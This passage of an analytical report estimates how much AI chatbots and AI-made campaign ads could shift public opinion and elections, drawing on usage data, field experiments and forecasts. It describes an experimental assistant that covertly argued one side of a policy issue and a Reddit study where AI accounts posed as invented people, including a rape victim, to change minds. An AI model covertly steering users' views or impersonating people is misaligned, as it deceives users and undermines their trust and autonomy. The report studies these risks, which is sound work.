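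Eight states is a small sample, so Free Systems made the same comparison for 210 topics. Only two topics rose more than politics in the states with May primaries. If primaries had no effect, politics would rank in the top three by chance about 1.4% of the time (3 / 210). The true effect is probably larger than the estimate, because Google searches for "primary election" in those states had already risen by April.

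Free Systems' figure of half a percent is less than a tenth of Anthropic's 5.75%, probably mainly because Free Systems counted conversations that were primarily about politics and public records, while Anthropic counted any that touched on politics or social issues. For a forecast, the narrower figure is more relevant if a chatbot is biased only when it describes candidates, and the broader one if it also slants passing remarks about taxes or policing.

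Free Systems also found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation. These conversations could still influence users, because an explanation can be slanted too.

### From conversations to voters

The same share of conversations about the election can involve very different numbers of voters. Suppose 1,000 people each have 60 conversations a month, and 0.5% of the 60,000 conversations, or 300, are about the election. If those 300 are spread randomly across the 1,000 people, about 260 people have at least one. If a small group of enthusiasts has all of them, at ten each, only 30 people do. The average is 0.3 conversations per person either way, but the total effect would probably be smaller in the second case, because enthusiasts are probably harder to persuade.

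Anthropic's figures cannot show which case is closer to true, and Free Systems acknowledges that its data do not separate repeat users from different ones. Some of Claude's users do not vote, and they may also differ from people who use other chatbots.

Polls count people rather than conversations. In October 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. As the example shows, this is compatible with a small share of conversations being about the election. Some people who planned to ask a chatbot probably never did, and others may have asked only one question.

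Research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm produced a much lower estimate of 650,000 political questions a week across chatbots, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. Of about 260 million American adults, 21% is 55 million people, who would need 84 weeks to ask one question each at that rate. The research may have counted a narrower set of questions, or the poll may have overstated use.

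Voters can also read AI answers without opening a chatbot. In *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries*, the campaign consultant Gehrke points out that search engines now show them above the usual links. On a phone, Google's AI summary often fills the first screen. Anthropic's figures don't include this exposure, and some people who saw such a summary may not have thought of it as using AI.

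### Campaign chatbots that text voters

Campaigns also used their own chatbots, mostly by text message. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* Few voters reply. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million voters whom the group considered undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded.

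| Outreach | Contacted | Responded | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin court election | 1.1 million people | 10,000 people | 0.9% |
| Vector Political, a texting company | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | about 1% of texts |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | not given | not given | 1.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' paid offer on Meta | 8,253 people | 73 people | 0.9% |

Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond. Of those, 10 to 20% exchange ten or more texts. The response rate is compatible with Vector's totals if campaigns texted the same people several times, or if many replies never became conversations.

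Conversations in Chen and colleagues' experiments raised support for a policy by 13 points immediately afterwards. If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had had a conversation that persuasive, Taylor would have gained about 1,300 votes, or 0.1% of the people texted. The real gain was probably smaller, because some of those people probably sent only a word or two and opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. Taylor won easily, so a gain of this size would not have changed the result.

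### The cost of a persuaded voter

A low response rate matters less if each response is cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated what campaigns would pay for each additional vote by dividing the cost of reaching a person by the effect that lasts about a month.

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
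| Chatbot, people recruited through a survey company | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering nothing | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |

Ads and chatbots had about the same effect in the survey experiments. The chatbots look cheaper largely because Chen and colleagues assumed that an ad would have only 1% of that effect in real life, while a chatbot would keep all of it. They chose 1% because it was the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert said 14%, which would bring the cost of a vote through YouTube ads down to about $7.

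That seems too cheap, given how little campaign contact achieves in field experiments. If we use Kalla and Broockman's average of 0.13 points for contact close to a general election, five-cent ads yield one vote for about $38. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, because their survey participants engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta did. Ads may therefore be at least as cost-effective as chatbots.

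Chatbots are also hard to scale. The survey company has about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that paid all of them to talk to a chatbot would gain about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes, even if the effect were only 1% of that in the survey. Chen and colleagues suspect that a political campaign would get fewer responses than their university did, so the projection of 57,000 votes from the Meta offer may be too high.

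### AI-made advertisements

Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI than in earlier elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found only 33 such ads by May 2026. Its reports *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put spending on them at just under $80 million by early September and $137 million by mid-October. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives a final figure of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the total for 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

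Even so, AI-made ads were a small part of the campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* reported that spending on all political ads had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August. The $187 million is about 6% of that, and a smaller share of the total by November.

However, the project's count is too low. Its researchers look for AI disclaimers, news reports about AI ads, and images that seem artificial, so they would probably miss an ad in which actors performed an AI-written script. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer. The count would also exaggerate the Republican share if Democrats used AI in less visible ways.

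Campaigns have a reason to leave AI disclaimers out of their ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes an experiment in which the foundation of a political consultants' association added these disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters distrusted the videos significantly more when they saw a disclaimer.

Unlike chatbots, these ads also cannot answer viewers' questions, and this difference matters most for persuasion. AI can make an ad quicker and cheaper to produce, but viewers still see a short video. If a Republican group would otherwise have paid for an ordinary ad, AI adds only the difference between the two ads' effects.

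### Looking for influence in the results

A year before the midterms, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one party would use AI much more than the other, which could give it a systematic advantage. Republicans did buy most of the AI-made ads, and they lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, the polls would have partly missed a late swing towards the Republicans. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

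Whether that is good evidence depends on how accurate polls normally are. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points across the races and the national House vote. The typical miss since 1998 is 2.8 points in either direction. If such misses follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 3.5 points.

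Suppose AI had produced a late swing of 5 points to the Republicans. Without it, the polls would have underestimated Democrats by 8.5 points, and a miss that large in either direction should happen in only about one election in 65. But a late swing of 1 point would imply an underlying miss of 4.5 points, which should happen in about one election in five. Tadepalli's argument is therefore reasonable evidence against a large, late, one-sided swing, but almost no evidence about a small one.

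Most plausible effects are small. If AI-made ads had reached every voter and shifted 0.13 points of the vote from one party to the other, the effect typical of campaign contact, the gap between the parties would have changed by about 0.26 points. Detecting a change that small reliably from polling errors alone would take about 1,400 elections.

The direction of the polling miss is also uncertain evidence, because it depends on which respondents the polls count. Morris thinks pollsters reached the right people but misjudged who would vote. In his September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, and Democrats were on course to win by about 14. By that measure, Republicans did slightly better than the polls suggested. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the miss Tadepalli relies on.

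Timing also makes persuasion hard to detect by comparing polls with results. Persuasion creates a gap between the two only if it happens after the polls or differs between the people polled and the people who vote. The Wesleyan Media Project had counted $137 million of the $187 million by mid-October, about when the final three weeks of polling began. If those ads changed opinions, the final polls would have reflected whatever effect remained. Likewise, a slanted assistant that people had used all year would shift both the polls and the votes, leaving no gap between them.

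Republicans' share of the ads is also a poor guide to which way AI pushed voters. Campaigns on both sides used chatbots. The Wisconsin group supported a liberal, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who used them despite being "personally pretty against AI". General-purpose assistants answered far more people than the campaign chatbots did, and any slant in their answers did not depend on who paid for ads. Some research finds that language models lean left on American politics, which would push votes towards the Democrats. The polling miss is not evidence of such a shift, since misjudged turnout can explain the miss.

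Tadepalli is more convincing when he argues that AI persuaders struggle to get anyone's attention. He cites the low response to campaign texts and OpenAI's first report on covert foreign campaigns that used its models. None of the five campaigns in the report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But assistants do not have this difficulty, because their users start the conversation.

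An assistant's influence would be hardest to detect in the low-profile contests where people most often ask it for help. If a tenth of the voters in a judicial race consulted a chatbot and its slant changed one in ten of their votes, 1% of the total vote would switch from one candidate to the other, enough to decide a close race. Pollsters rarely survey such races, so there would usually be no forecast to compare with the result.

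## Putting the numbers together in a population forecast

Nobody has measured how far chatbots have shifted public opinion, and election results are too noisy to show it. A forecast therefore has to combine evidence from separate cases, each covering only part of the process. If a company quietly used a popular assistant to push one little-discussed issue, a reasonable estimate is that public opinion would shift by about half a percentage point after a year. The evidence is also compatible with a shift of a tenth of a point or of three points.

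### What each case measured

| Case | Design | Exposure and duration | Effect | How much lasted | Spread to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, 2000 | Natural experiment | 17% of Americans in an average week, for up to four years | 0.4 to 0.7 points of the vote in towns with the channel in the original study, 0.3 to 0.4 with corrected data | Still there in 2004, but so was Fox | Local spread included |
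| Online ads on Facebook | Randomised | One campaign | 0.0036 SD on purchases (median) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Texas television ads | Randomised | Up to three weeks | 4.7 points | Almost nothing after a week | Local spread included |
| Online campaign ads, 2020 | Randomised | About 750 impressions in eight months | 0.7-point gap in turnout | Not measured | Not measured |
| Facebook voting message | Randomised | One day | 0.2 to 0.4 points of turnout | Not measured | 2 to 5 indirect votes per direct vote |
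| One persuasive AI conversation | Survey experiment | About ten minutes | About 0.35 SD on policy issues | 40% after a month, 15% after five to ten months | Not measured |
| Covert assistant | Field experiment | 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks | 0.034 SD | Not measured | Not measured |
| 2026 midterms | Usage records | About 0.5% of Claude conversations | Too small to detect | Not measured | Not measured |

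In most of these cases, persuasion in ordinary life had a small effect when averaged over everyone it was meant to reach. The Texas ads are the exception, but their larger effect had nearly disappeared a week later. When researchers followed an effect over time, it usually shrank most in the first days or weeks.

The measured effect of a single contact varies widely across the cases. One AI conversation moved opinions by about 0.35 SD, while the presidential ads that Coppock and colleagues tested moved voting intentions by 0.014 SD. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in topic. When Chen and colleagues compared an ad and a chatbot on the same immigration policy, the ad had about two thirds of the chatbot's effect.

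The gaps in the table are a bigger problem than the disagreements. Only the Facebook voting experiments measured how an effect spread from person to person, and they measured turnout, not opinion. Only survey experiments have followed the effect of an AI conversation for more than a few months. A forecaster therefore has to take estimates of exposure from one group of people, retention from a second and spread from a third, and hope that the groups are similar enough.

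### Multiplying up from one conversation

The obvious method is to multiply the effect of one conversation by the number of relevant conversations. We can check this method against the eight-week experiment, because Velez and colleagues measured the result as well as both numbers.

One overt conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.36 SD. The covert assistant mentioned basic income in 2.2 conversations per person, so the method predicts a shift of 0.36 × 2.2, or 0.79 SD. That would move an evenly split public to a 79–21 split. The measured shift was 0.034 SD, so the prediction is about 23 times too large.

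Most of the error has identifiable causes. The assistant clearly argued its side in only 1.2 conversations per person, which lowers the prediction to 0.43 SD. Its covert arguments were also about a quarter as long as the overt ones. If persuasion were proportional to length, the prediction would fall to 0.11 SD.

That is still three times the measured effect. Fading explains part of the difference, since only about 60% of the effect in the social media pilot remained after three weeks. Repetition may explain some of the rest, since people who heard any arguments heard about two and a half on average, and the second may have added less than the first.

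These corrections would all have been hard to predict. Even Velez and colleagues overestimated how many people would encounter the topic. A forecast that starts from a survey experiment will probably be far too high unless it includes corrections that only a field experiment can supply, so it is simpler to start from the field experiment.

### Starting from the field result

Suppose 30% of adults use an assistant that covertly argues one side of an issue, and it affects them as much as it affected the participants. The average shift across all adults is then

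0.034 SD × 0.30 ≈ 0.01 SD

or about 0.4 percentage points on an evenly split question. This is roughly what Fox News did to the vote in 2000 in the towns that carried it, although a policy opinion is easier to move than a vote.

The 30% is an assumption based on ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. Ipsos (2026) found in March that 31% of American adults had used it in the past week. Other surveys give higher figures, such as the 43% that Edison Research found in May, according to PPC Land. Smaller providers reach far fewer people. Epoch AI, which ran the March survey with Ipsos, estimated that 3 to 4% of adults used Claude each week in March and April. With everything else unchanged, the forecast would be about 0.6 points at 43% and 0.05 points at 4%.

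Weekly users may also use an assistant less than the participants, who were paid to have ten conversations a week and averaged about eight. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that 19% of adults used AI at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8% in March. If only that 19% were affected, and they all used the same assistant, the shift would be about 0.26 points.

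The 0.034 already includes people who never saw the assistant mention basic income, so multiplying it by 60%, the share who did, would wrongly lower the forecast from 0.4 points to 0.25.

Assumptions about exposure can change a persuasion estimate much more than this. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political blame and donations, the same measured effect implies a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the message reached everyone who could have seen it, and 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them. As with Fox News, each rate can be used only with the measure of exposure it was calculated from.

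Another difficulty is that the experimental assistant argued against each participant's own view, whereas a company with an agenda would argue the same side to everyone. Opponents of basic income moved 0.057 SD towards it, and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. The difference in size is about one standard error, so chance could explain it, but these two figures are the closest available evidence on a one-sided campaign.

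About 33% of participants opposed basic income at the start, 7% were neutral and 60% supported it. If a campaign in favour moved only opponents and neutral people, each by 0.057 SD, the average shift among users would be 0.40 × 0.057, or 0.023 SD. If it also made supporters more favourable by the same amount, the average would be 0.057 SD. The same calculation for a campaign against basic income gives 0.015 to 0.022 SD. The original 0.034 SD is within the full range of 0.015 to 0.057 SD, but nobody has tested what happens when an assistant argues for something its user already believes.

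### Three scenarios

The forecast so far covers eight weeks. Longer forecasts depend on who is doing the persuading and how.

In the first scenario, nobody intends to persuade anyone, but most assistants give answers with a similar slant on some issue. In the second, one large provider covertly steers its users, as in the experiment. In the third, a campaign openly invites people to talk to a chatbot that argues its case.

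For each scenario, we multiply the inputs in the table to get the average shift among all adults. **Every range in the table is an assumption**, including those that start from data, and is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The five-year range is in brackets where it differs.

| Assumed input | Unintended common slant | Covert steering by one provider | Open advocacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
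| Adults reached | 50–65% use AI weekly (60–90%) | 15–45% use the assistant (20–70%) | 0.04–1% have a conversation each month (0.1–2.5%) |
| Relevant conversations per user each month | 0.02–0.5 (0.04–1) | Included in the effect | Included in the row above |
| Effect on a user | 0.01–0.1 SD per conversation | 0.01–0.07 SD after eight weeks | 0.1–0.4 SD per conversation |
| Frequency and force of arguments, relative to the experiment | Not used | ⅓–3 | Not used |
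| Share left after opposition, distrust and lost users | 0.2–0.8 | 0.4–1 (0.2–1) | 0.3–1 |
| Build-up over time | 1–6 (1–15) | 1–6 (1–15) | 1–6 (1–15) |
| Spread to other people | 1–1.5 (1–2) | 1–1.5 (1–2) | 1–1.5 (1–2) |

Surveys support the first row best. Ipsos (2026) found that half of American adults had used an AI service in the past week, and SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) gives 65% for May. The five-year ranges are based on the assumption that use will keep growing. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), the share of adults who ever use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though a change in question wording may account for some of the rise.

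For open advocacy, the low end is based on the paid invitation that Chen and colleagues placed on Meta, which about 0.9% of viewers accepted. If a campaign showed it to half of all adults once a year, about 0.04% of all adults would have a conversation each month. The high end assumes that a provider promotes the conversations to its own users.

The number of relevant conversations in the first scenario depends on the issue. In the eight-week experiment, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, the midterms in 0.7% and economic problems in 1.8%. For someone with 35 conversations a month, that is about 0.01, 0.25 and 0.6 conversations a month. The effect per conversation is mostly guesswork. Its upper limit is a little over half of the 0.17 SD that participants moved when the researchers paid them to discuss social media with a deliberately one-sided assistant.

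The build-up range covers different assumptions about how quickly effects fade. It expresses the accumulated shift as a multiple of the shift after eight weeks for covert steering, and of one month's new effect in the other scenarios. If everything fades within weeks, the multiple stays near 1. If 55% of each effect disappears within days and the rest has a half-life of six months, which fits the follow-ups of AI conversations, the multiple is 3 to 4 after one year and 4 to 5 after five years.

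If the slower part never faded, the multiple would be about 6 after one year and almost 30 after five. We use 15 as the upper limit for five years because people would probably respond less to arguments they had already heard.

To combine the inputs, imagine drawing each one at random many times and multiplying the draws. If each input follows a lognormal distribution, in which doubling the middle value is as likely as halving it, the product has the same kind of distribution and no simulation is necessary. The middle value of each input is the square root of its low end times its high end. For one year of covert steering, the middle values give

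0.26 × 0.0265 × 1 × 0.63 × 2.45 × 1.22 ≈ 0.013 SD

or about 0.5 percentage points. The width of the range comes from

log(high / low) of the total = √(sum of the squares of log(high / low) for each input)

which makes the top of the range about 42 times the bottom. Simply multiplying all the high ends together would give 0.85 SD, enough to turn an even split into 80 to 20. That would require every uncertain input to be near its maximum at once.

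| Scenario | After one year: middle | After one year: 90% range | After five years: middle | After five years: 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unintended common slant | 0.1 points | 0.01–0.9 | 0.4 points | 0.03–5 |
| Covert steering by one provider | 0.5 points | 0.1–3 | 1 point | 0.1–9 |
| Open advocacy | 0.03 points | 0.003–0.2 | 0.1 points | 0.01–1 |

The shifts in the table are for one evenly split question. Covert steering produces the largest shift because it combines a large audience with an assistant that looks for chances to argue. Open advocacy persuades each person far more but reaches very few people. The common slant has a small effect on any one issue, but it could affect hundreds of issues at once. If those shifts all favoured the same political side, they might matter more together than one would expect from the table.

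The five-year ranges are too wide to be very useful. They include shifts too small for polls to detect and shifts large enough to change national politics, so the middle values are not precise predictions.

### Which inputs matter most

The squared terms in the formula also show how much of the uncertainty comes from each input. The table gives each input's share after one year and after five years.

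| Input | Common slant | Covert steering | Open advocacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often people hear about the issue, and how forcefully | 49%, 41% | 34%, 23% | 61%, 48% |
| Effect on a user | 25%, 21% | 27%, 18% | 11%, 9% |
| Build-up over time | 15%, 29% | 23%, 36% | 19%, 34% |
| Opposition, distrust and lost users | 9%, 8% | 6%, 13% | 8%, 7% |
| Number of people using the assistant | under 1%, 1% | 9%, 8% | Included in the first row |
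| Spread to other people | 1%, 2% | 1%, 2% | 1%, 2% |

In a one-year forecast, the largest source of uncertainty is how often the issue comes up, or how often people agree to a conversation. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues for something similar across digital media. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

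Over five years, fading becomes about as important, and in the covert scenario it matters most. Experiments on repeated messages do little to narrow the range. When Baum and colleagues compared two doses of a Fox News article with one, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of a single dose. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a second dose of partisan news added to the effect, but by less than the first.

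*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* suggests that AI persuasion may last longer than persuasion by people because chatbots can tailor their arguments precisely. Its evidence is a shift in moral judgements that was still present after 14 days, but 14 days is too short to distinguish the low end of the build-up range from the high end. Other experiments have also found that tailoring adds little.

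The ranking partly reflects the ranges we chose, since a wider range gets a larger share of the uncertainty. Spread between people ranks last because the online cascade studies suggest it adds only a modest amount. If we allowed for as much spread as in Facebook's 2010 experiment, with a multiplier of up to 5.7, it would account for about 18% of the uncertainty in the first year of covert steering, and the middle forecast would roughly double. That experiment is a poor guide to opinions, but nobody has direct evidence for the smaller figure.

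### What could break the extrapolation

The calculation also wrongly treats the inputs as independent. A provider that argues more forcefully will probably lose more users, which makes the most extreme totals less likely. But people who use an assistant more may come to trust it more, which makes those totals more likely. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was larger among those who had used the assistant most beforehand, but the differences between most groups of participants could easily be due to chance.

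Assistants that start conversations could change the forecast most. The experimental assistant had instructions to raise basic income at most once per conversation. When it forced a mention at the end of a reply, a second model often removed that paragraph before the user saw it. Before the researchers put economic topics on the home page and in the daily digest, about 32 more participants encountered basic income for the first time each week. Afterwards, roughly 125 did. A provider controls its own home page and notifications, so it could create openings for a topic in the same way without changing how the assistant argues.

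Future models may be more persuasive, particularly if developers train them for it. Experiments may also understate what current models can do, because researchers follow ethical rules that a manipulator would ignore. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and changed more minds than about 98% of human users did.

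Other changes would make the effect smaller. Participants with the covert assistant were about 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it, and ordinary users can switch to a rival in seconds. Many already use more than one service. In the Ipsos survey, the shares using each service add up to about 83% of adults, but only half of adults used any service, so users averaged between one and two in the past week. Using several services dilutes one provider's influence but does little to reduce the effect of a slant that the providers share.

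Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly read messages about climate change. Those who trusted scientific authority became more supportive of action, while those who distrusted it found the messages exhausting and became less supportive. If users knew which way their assistant was slanted, the slant might push their views apart and leave the average almost unchanged.

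The scenarios leave out the AI summaries above Google's search results, which 60% of American adults read, according to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026). These summaries are short and people may only glance at them, but they reach people who never open a chatbot. A common slant that extended to search would affect more people than the first scenario assumes.

### Published forecasts and judgements

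Few people have published a number for the total effect. Chen and colleagues came closest to an expert forecast when they asked 12 experts how much of a video ad's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

The eight-week experiment allows a rough comparison, although it tested a chatbot and not an ad. The covert effect was 9% of the overt one averaged over everyone assigned, and 19% among people who were exposed because of their assignment. The median expert's answer, 14%, lies between the two. Multiplying the overt effect of 0.36 SD by 14%, and then by 30% for the share of people in the audience, gives 0.015 SD, or about 0.6 percentage points. The full range of expert answers gives 0.04 to 2.6 points, which is not much narrower than the range for a year of covert steering.

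Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, rates present-day AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in general. This is lower than the experiments suggest, because Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world. The small middle forecasts are consistent with that apparent lack of influence. But observers would not notice a shift of half a point, so the absence of visible effects can rule out only the upper part of the range.

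Simon expects the difficulty of getting attention and changing settled views to limit AI persuasion "for the foreseeable future". The difficulty of getting attention explains why the forecast for open advocacy is so low, but it applies less to an assistant that people already use every day. The difficulty of changing settled views is a good reason to expect smaller shifts on abortion or a presidential race than on basic income. Even with these limits, opinion on an unfamiliar issue could shift by a few points over five years, but only if most of the uncertain inputs turn out to be high.

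### When a fraction of a point matters

A shift of half a point changes an outcome only if the result was already very close. Suppose the vote shares in a set of competitive races are scattered around an even split with a standard deviation of 5 points. Moving half a percent of voters from one side to the other would change the winner in about 4% of those races, and moving a tenth of a percent would change it in about 0.8%.

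The smaller figure may be more realistic for candidates. A single AI conversation moved ratings of presidential candidates about a quarter to a third as far as it moved opinions on policy, so half a point on basic income might correspond to little more than a tenth of a point in a presidential race. A shift that small can still decide an election. About six million people voted in Florida in 2000, so a tenth of a percent would have been about 6,000 voters, roughly 11 times George W. Bush's winning margin.

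Referendums on unfamiliar subjects are more exposed because voters can't rely on party labels. A half-point shift would still leave most results unchanged. On an issue that never goes to a vote, politicians would be unlikely to notice a shift of that size.

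## Studies that could settle the size of the effect

The forecast range is wide largely because nobody knows how often ordinary users get a slanted answer on a given subject, or how much of the answer's effect remains a year later. Researchers have studied similar questions on Facebook, Instagram and X, in some cases with several times as many participants as the eight-week chatbot experiment. They mostly found little effect on political attitudes, but their designs could easily have missed a slow shift shared by many people.

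### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook's owner, Meta, worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting users. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor the findings, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

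Three of the experiments changed what people saw. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some users the newest posts first instead of letting an algorithm choose (described in Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% (*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, 2026). None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes.

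Nyhan and colleagues ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 participants that reduced like-minded content from 54% to 36% of what people saw. Most of their estimates were close to zero, but this is weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds, because across all eight outcomes they could confidently rule out only effects larger than 0.12 SD. On an evenly split question, 0.12 SD is almost 5 percentage points, which is above the top of the one-year forecast for covert steering. Participants also saw only about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. Politics makes up about 7% of what a typical user sees, so perhaps four of those posts were political.

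*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid some of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid a control group $25 to stay off for one week. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news (by 0.10 SD) and took less part in politics, mainly online (by 0.17 SD). Polarisation on issues barely changed, and the confidence interval rules out effects beyond 0.04 SD.

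Leaving Facebook also seemed to reduce Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote by about 1.2 points, but this result missed the researchers' threshold for significance after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Even an experiment with almost 20,000 people could not settle whether a one-point effect was real.

Researchers also disagree about what the control groups saw. Guess and colleagues reported that Facebook's algorithm showed people 41% less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed. However, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% while changes were in place. If the changes had that effect throughout the experiment, and only on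 the algorithmic feed, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, not 41% (0.59 / 0.76 = 0.78). That period overlapped only partly with the experiment, so the true figure is probably between the two.

This also matters for the experiment on untrustworthy sources, because a control feed with less content from those sources leaves less to remove. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a critique from the University of Technology Sydney, adds that the researchers counted as trustworthy anything Facebook's detection missed. AI companies also update their models and instructions, so a trial of an assistant would need a dated record of every change.

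### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X let users choose between a newest-first feed and an algorithmic one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to keep a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Among the rest, who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect.

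One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the algorithm was gone. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, made a similar objection to the 2020 experiments. She argued that thousands of users had already joined huge groups by then, and that these groups would have filled their feeds with problematic posts however Facebook sorted them (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

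The contrast is not conclusive. People who had chosen the newest-first feed may have been easier to influence for reasons the researchers could not measure. The 0.12 SD estimate is also about the smallest effect that a group of 1,200 could reliably detect, so the true effect may well be smaller. But the result suggests that an experiment that removes an influence can fail to detect the effect of introducing it.

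### Why a few weeks cannot show the effect of years

Suppose chatbots have shifted their long-term users' beliefs by 0.10 SD over several years, and an experimenter pays some of those users to stop for six weeks. If the shift fades along the curve used in the forecast, where the slow part has a half-life of six months, the people who stopped would lose only about a sixth of it. The two groups would then differ by 0.017 SD, and the experimenter would probably not detect the difference.

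Changing one person's account also leaves everyone else's unchanged. If a platform has influenced what newspapers cover, how politicians talk or what friends believe, it has influenced both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them misses that part of its effect. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing Facebook for everybody could have quite different consequences from removing it for a few thousand people.

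Nyhan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their design cannot measure effects that build up over years, and call for longer experiments and experiments on new users. They did look for differences by how long people had been on Facebook, and found no sign of any.

### How many people an AI study would need

The sample-size rule from the advertising research gives the number of people who must complete the final survey. A planner must recruit more than that, because some people drop out and others never encounter the topic. In the eight-week experiment, 81% answered the final survey, and assignment raised exposure to an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the required number by 0.81 corrects for dropout. To estimate the effect on exposed people, the planner must also divide by 0.51², because partial exposure shrinks the average effect.

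| People to recruit for each arm | To detect 0.03 SD | To detect 0.01 SD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone responds, and earlier answers predict 80% of the variation | 3,500 | 31,400 |
| 81% respond | 4,300 | 39,000 |
| 81% respond and about half are exposed | 16,600 | 149,000 |
| The same, but earlier answers predict only 50% | 41,400 | 373,000 |

The last row is more realistic for a study that lasts a year or more, since old answers predict new ones less well as time passes.

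The standard error in the eight-week experiment was 0.018 SD, so it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 SD (2.80 × 0.018). If the true effect was 0.034 SD, a two-sided test had only about an even chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of 0.01 SD would have taken about 65,000 people in the final survey. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to recruit 3,160 participants, so recruiting enough people this way would take about 125 million emails. Only a company that already has the users could realistically run an experiment of that size.

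Dropout can bias even a very large study. In the Facebook deactivation experiment, 91% of one group and 89% of the other completed the main survey, and that gap could be enough to produce a false effect of 0.01 SD. Allcott and colleagues found no sign of substantial bias, but they were not trying to measure effects that small.

### Trials run by a provider

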